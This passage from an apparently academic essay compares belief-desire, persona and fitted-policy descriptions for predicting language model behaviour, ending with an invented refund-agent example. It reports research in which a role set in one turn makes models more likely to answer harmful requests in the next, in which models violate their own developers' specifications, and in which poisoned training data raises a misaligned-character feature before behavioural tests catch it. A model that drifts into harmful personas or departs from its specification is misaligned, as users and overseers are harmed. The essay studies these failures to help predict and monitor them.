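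Drift matters because it is associated with bad behaviour. Lu and colleagues gave a model a role in one turn of a conversation and asked it for something harmful in the next. The further the model was from the assistant after the first turn, the more often it tended to give harmful answers in the second. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so distance accounted for between 15 and 27 per cent of the variation. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers, so much of the remaining variation must depend on which role the model has drifted towards.

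"This model is a harmless assistant" therefore needs the same hedge as the belief-desire law. The hedge meets Pietroski and Rey's standard fairly well, because a researcher can measure the drift before anyone makes the harmful request, and so has evidence of interference that is independent of the failure. But as the angel and the demon show, nobody can yet replace "other things being equal" with "provided that it hasn't drifted".

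### What has the beliefs

If a model can change character in the middle of a conversation, an observer who attributes beliefs and desires has to decide what she is attributing them to. One set of desires is unlikely to fit the model, meaning the architecture and the fixed numbers that training produced, because the same model behaves very differently in different conversations. The computer running the model is no better a candidate, since a conversation can pass through several data centres and the same chip can process many conversations at once.

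In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we are talking to a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. The prefix leaves open whether these are real beliefs and desires. He thinks the quasi-agent is a virtual entity tied to a conversation thread. As Beckmann and Butlin explain his view, the same individual continues even if the company switches models halfway through.

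Beckmann and Butlin disagree about the switch. They prefer the virtual instance, their term for one model running on one conversation. While a model writes, it stores intermediate results about the earlier text and uses them to choose later words. Researchers found that when Claude had to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it represented the word "rabbit" before it began the next line. A different model can't use these stored results and has to work out its own from the transcript. If it took over after the words "His hunger", it might end the line on "habit" instead. An observer who had correctly attributed the plan to end on "rabbit" would then predict the wrong word, even though the thread had continued unbroken.

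Beckmann and Butlin also introduce two candidates based on personas. An instance-persona is the part of a conversation in which one persona is active, so a conversation can contain several. A model-persona is the set of mechanisms that produce a persona in every conversation where it appears. Their example is "Aura", Chalmers's name for the supposedly conscious entity that some users believe they have brought out in a chatbot. In a small experiment, they took a conversation in which a model had turned into Aura and edited only the stored results for its own earlier replies, moving them towards the assistant persona. When asked "who are you?", the model called itself a ghost in the machine ten times out of ten before the edit, and a language model every time afterwards. The persona apparently persisted at least partly through those stored results.

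Goldstein and Lederman, who take an interpretationist view, describe a virtual instance as desiring to be helpful, honest and harmless, and to achieve whatever goals the prompt supplies. Beckmann and Butlin argue that a scheme based on personas would be more accurate, since it could predict Aura's behaviour, and would still be simple, since there seem to be few stable personas. This is plausible, but they don't compare the accuracy of the two schemes. A persona called Aura also helps an observer predict behaviour only if she can say beforehand when it will appear, because applying the name afterwards only relabels behaviour she failed to predict.

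Beckmann and Butlin themselves raise the best objection to treating personas as the bearers of beliefs and desires. If a user mentions that her flight leaves on Tuesday and the model then switches to the persona Aura, Aura can still use the information. It might therefore be best to attribute beliefs about such facts to the whole conversation and desires to the current persona. But this division may be too simple, because they also cite evidence that a model's internal representation of what is true can vary with the persona.

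Smolin and Wilder tested part of this question by having a model reason about a case 20 times. After each piece of reasoning, they asked it the same 16 questions and used some of the answers to predict the rest. Answers that followed a different piece of reasoning about the same case usually helped with the prediction, but answers that followed the same piece helped more, sometimes much more. So different conversations with one model seem to share a rough belief about a patient, which the reasoning in each conversation then alters. An observer should therefore attribute the belief to the model when predicting a new conversation, and to the instance when predicting the next answer in an existing one.

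They did not vary the persona, but their method would allow it. With the patient and the reasoning kept the same, answers given under one persona might predict each other better than answers given under different personas. That result would provide the evidence that Beckmann and Butlin's argument lacks.

### Rules on paper and functions from data

Models do not always follow their developers' written rules, which seem the easiest description to use because they already exist. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues (2025) checked 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements in the developers' published specifications, using the developers' own models as judges. They found gaps in compliance of up to 20 per cent.

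The rules are least useful for prediction where they conflict. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Jifan Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated requests that forced a choice between two legitimate values and gave them to twelve leading models. The models' answers diverged significantly on more than 70,000 requests. The researchers also checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own specification, and frequent violations were 5 to 13 times as common on the requests that divided the models most. Under the specification, a model should assume that users mean well but also avoid helping with harm, and these rules conflict when a request could be innocent or dangerous depending on who sends it. The AI models used as judges agreed only moderately about which answers broke the rules. So an observer may not know which answer the rules require, even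 if the model will obey them.

Using a specification to predict also requires a hedge. A specification describes what a model should do, so we have to add that the model does it, other things being equal. How many of the rules apply also depends on what the model believes. To predict how a model will follow a rule against helping people who intend harm, an observer needs to know what the model thinks the user intends.

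A fitted function avoids these difficulties because it makes no reference to what anyone intended. Smolin and Wilder argue that inferred beliefs, unlike an ordinary statistical predictor, carry over to kinds of decision for which the observer has no examples. They don't report fitting such a predictor for comparison, but a simple case illustrates the point. A function fitted only to prompts that state a probability threshold can't be applied to a prompt that offers a bet. The observer could add the rule that turns a bet's payoffs into a threshold and include the model's stated probability as an input. But she would then have added a belief and a rule of rational choice, so the result would be a belief-desire description even if she didn't call it one.

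A more flexible function, such as a second language model trained on thousands of transcripts of the first, might predict answers to bets quite well without being given any information about thresholds. The most faithful policy description would be an exact copy of the system, run on the new prompt. Even that wouldn't predict every answer, because language models' outputs are usually partly random. Nor could anyone read the copy to find out what the system is like.

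### A fair comparison

A fitted function should be hard to beat on familiar cases, since it can reproduce the frequencies in the data. For new cases, the evidence for inferred beliefs is the most precise, because Smolin and Wilder scored their predictions on new framings and new subjects. Personas have carried over much further, from cars to bank robbery, but they predict the general direction of a change better than particular answers. They are also by far the shortest descriptions, although a description can be short because it relies mostly on the reader's knowledge of human characters.

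Warning of failure may be the most useful of these virtues in practice. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training data, the feature for morally questionable characters was clearly more active at 5 per cent bad data, but their test of behaviour detected no misalignment until the share reached 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code. An observer using inferred beliefs gets a different kind of warning, since she can expect most errors when the belief is close to the threshold. A plain fitted function gives no warning unless someone adds a check for inputs unlike those it was fitted to.

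These results come from different models and different tasks, so they don't show which description is best. A fair comparison would test all three on the same situations, with the same information and the same scoring method. Three people could study the same transcripts and write descriptions of equal length, one in terms of beliefs and desires, one in terms of character, and one in terms of rules or frequencies. Readers who had never seen the system would then each use one description to predict what it does in situations that none of the writers had seen. Another group would predict without a description, to show how much readers could guess anyway. If the writer of the persona description can look at the model's activations, the other two writers must be able to as well.

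Here is an invented example. An AI agent handles requests for refunds at a shop. The descriptions are:

- **Belief and desire:** it wants to refund damaged goods and nothing else, and believes customers' photographs unless it has evidence against them.
- **Persona:** it is a kind shop assistant who hates to disappoint people.
- **Fitted policy:** it pays 95 per cent of cheap claims with a photograph and 5 per cent of expensive claims without one.

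Each reader gives a probability that the agent will grant a refund. The score is the squared difference between that probability and the result, which is 1 for a refund and 0 for a refusal. Lower scores are better, and a reader who always says 0.5 scores 0.25.

| Request | Result | Belief and desire | Persona | Fitted policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar: broken cup, $20, photograph | Refund | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
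| Familiar: unwanted coat, $90, no photograph | Refusal | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| New: broken lamp, $20, photograph, but a mistaken note from the warehouse says it shows another lamp | Refusal | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| New: unwanted coat, $90, no photograph, after a long and tearful conversation | Refund | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Average score, familiar requests | | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.0025 |
| Average score, new requests | | 0.325 | 0.265 | 0.9025 |

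The fitted policy does best on familiar requests and the persona on new ones, while belief and desire have the best average over all four (0.17, against 0.18 and 0.45). The fitted policy would beat belief and desire if fewer than about one request in 78 were new. Whoever runs the test should therefore fix the share of new requests in advance, or report results for the two kinds of request separately.

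Someone who used beliefs and desires for the lamp and the persona for the tearful customer would have predicted better than all three. But she would have had to say beforehand that the agent's usual desires stop being a good guide in long emotional conversations, and this exception is part of what "other things being equal" left unspecified.
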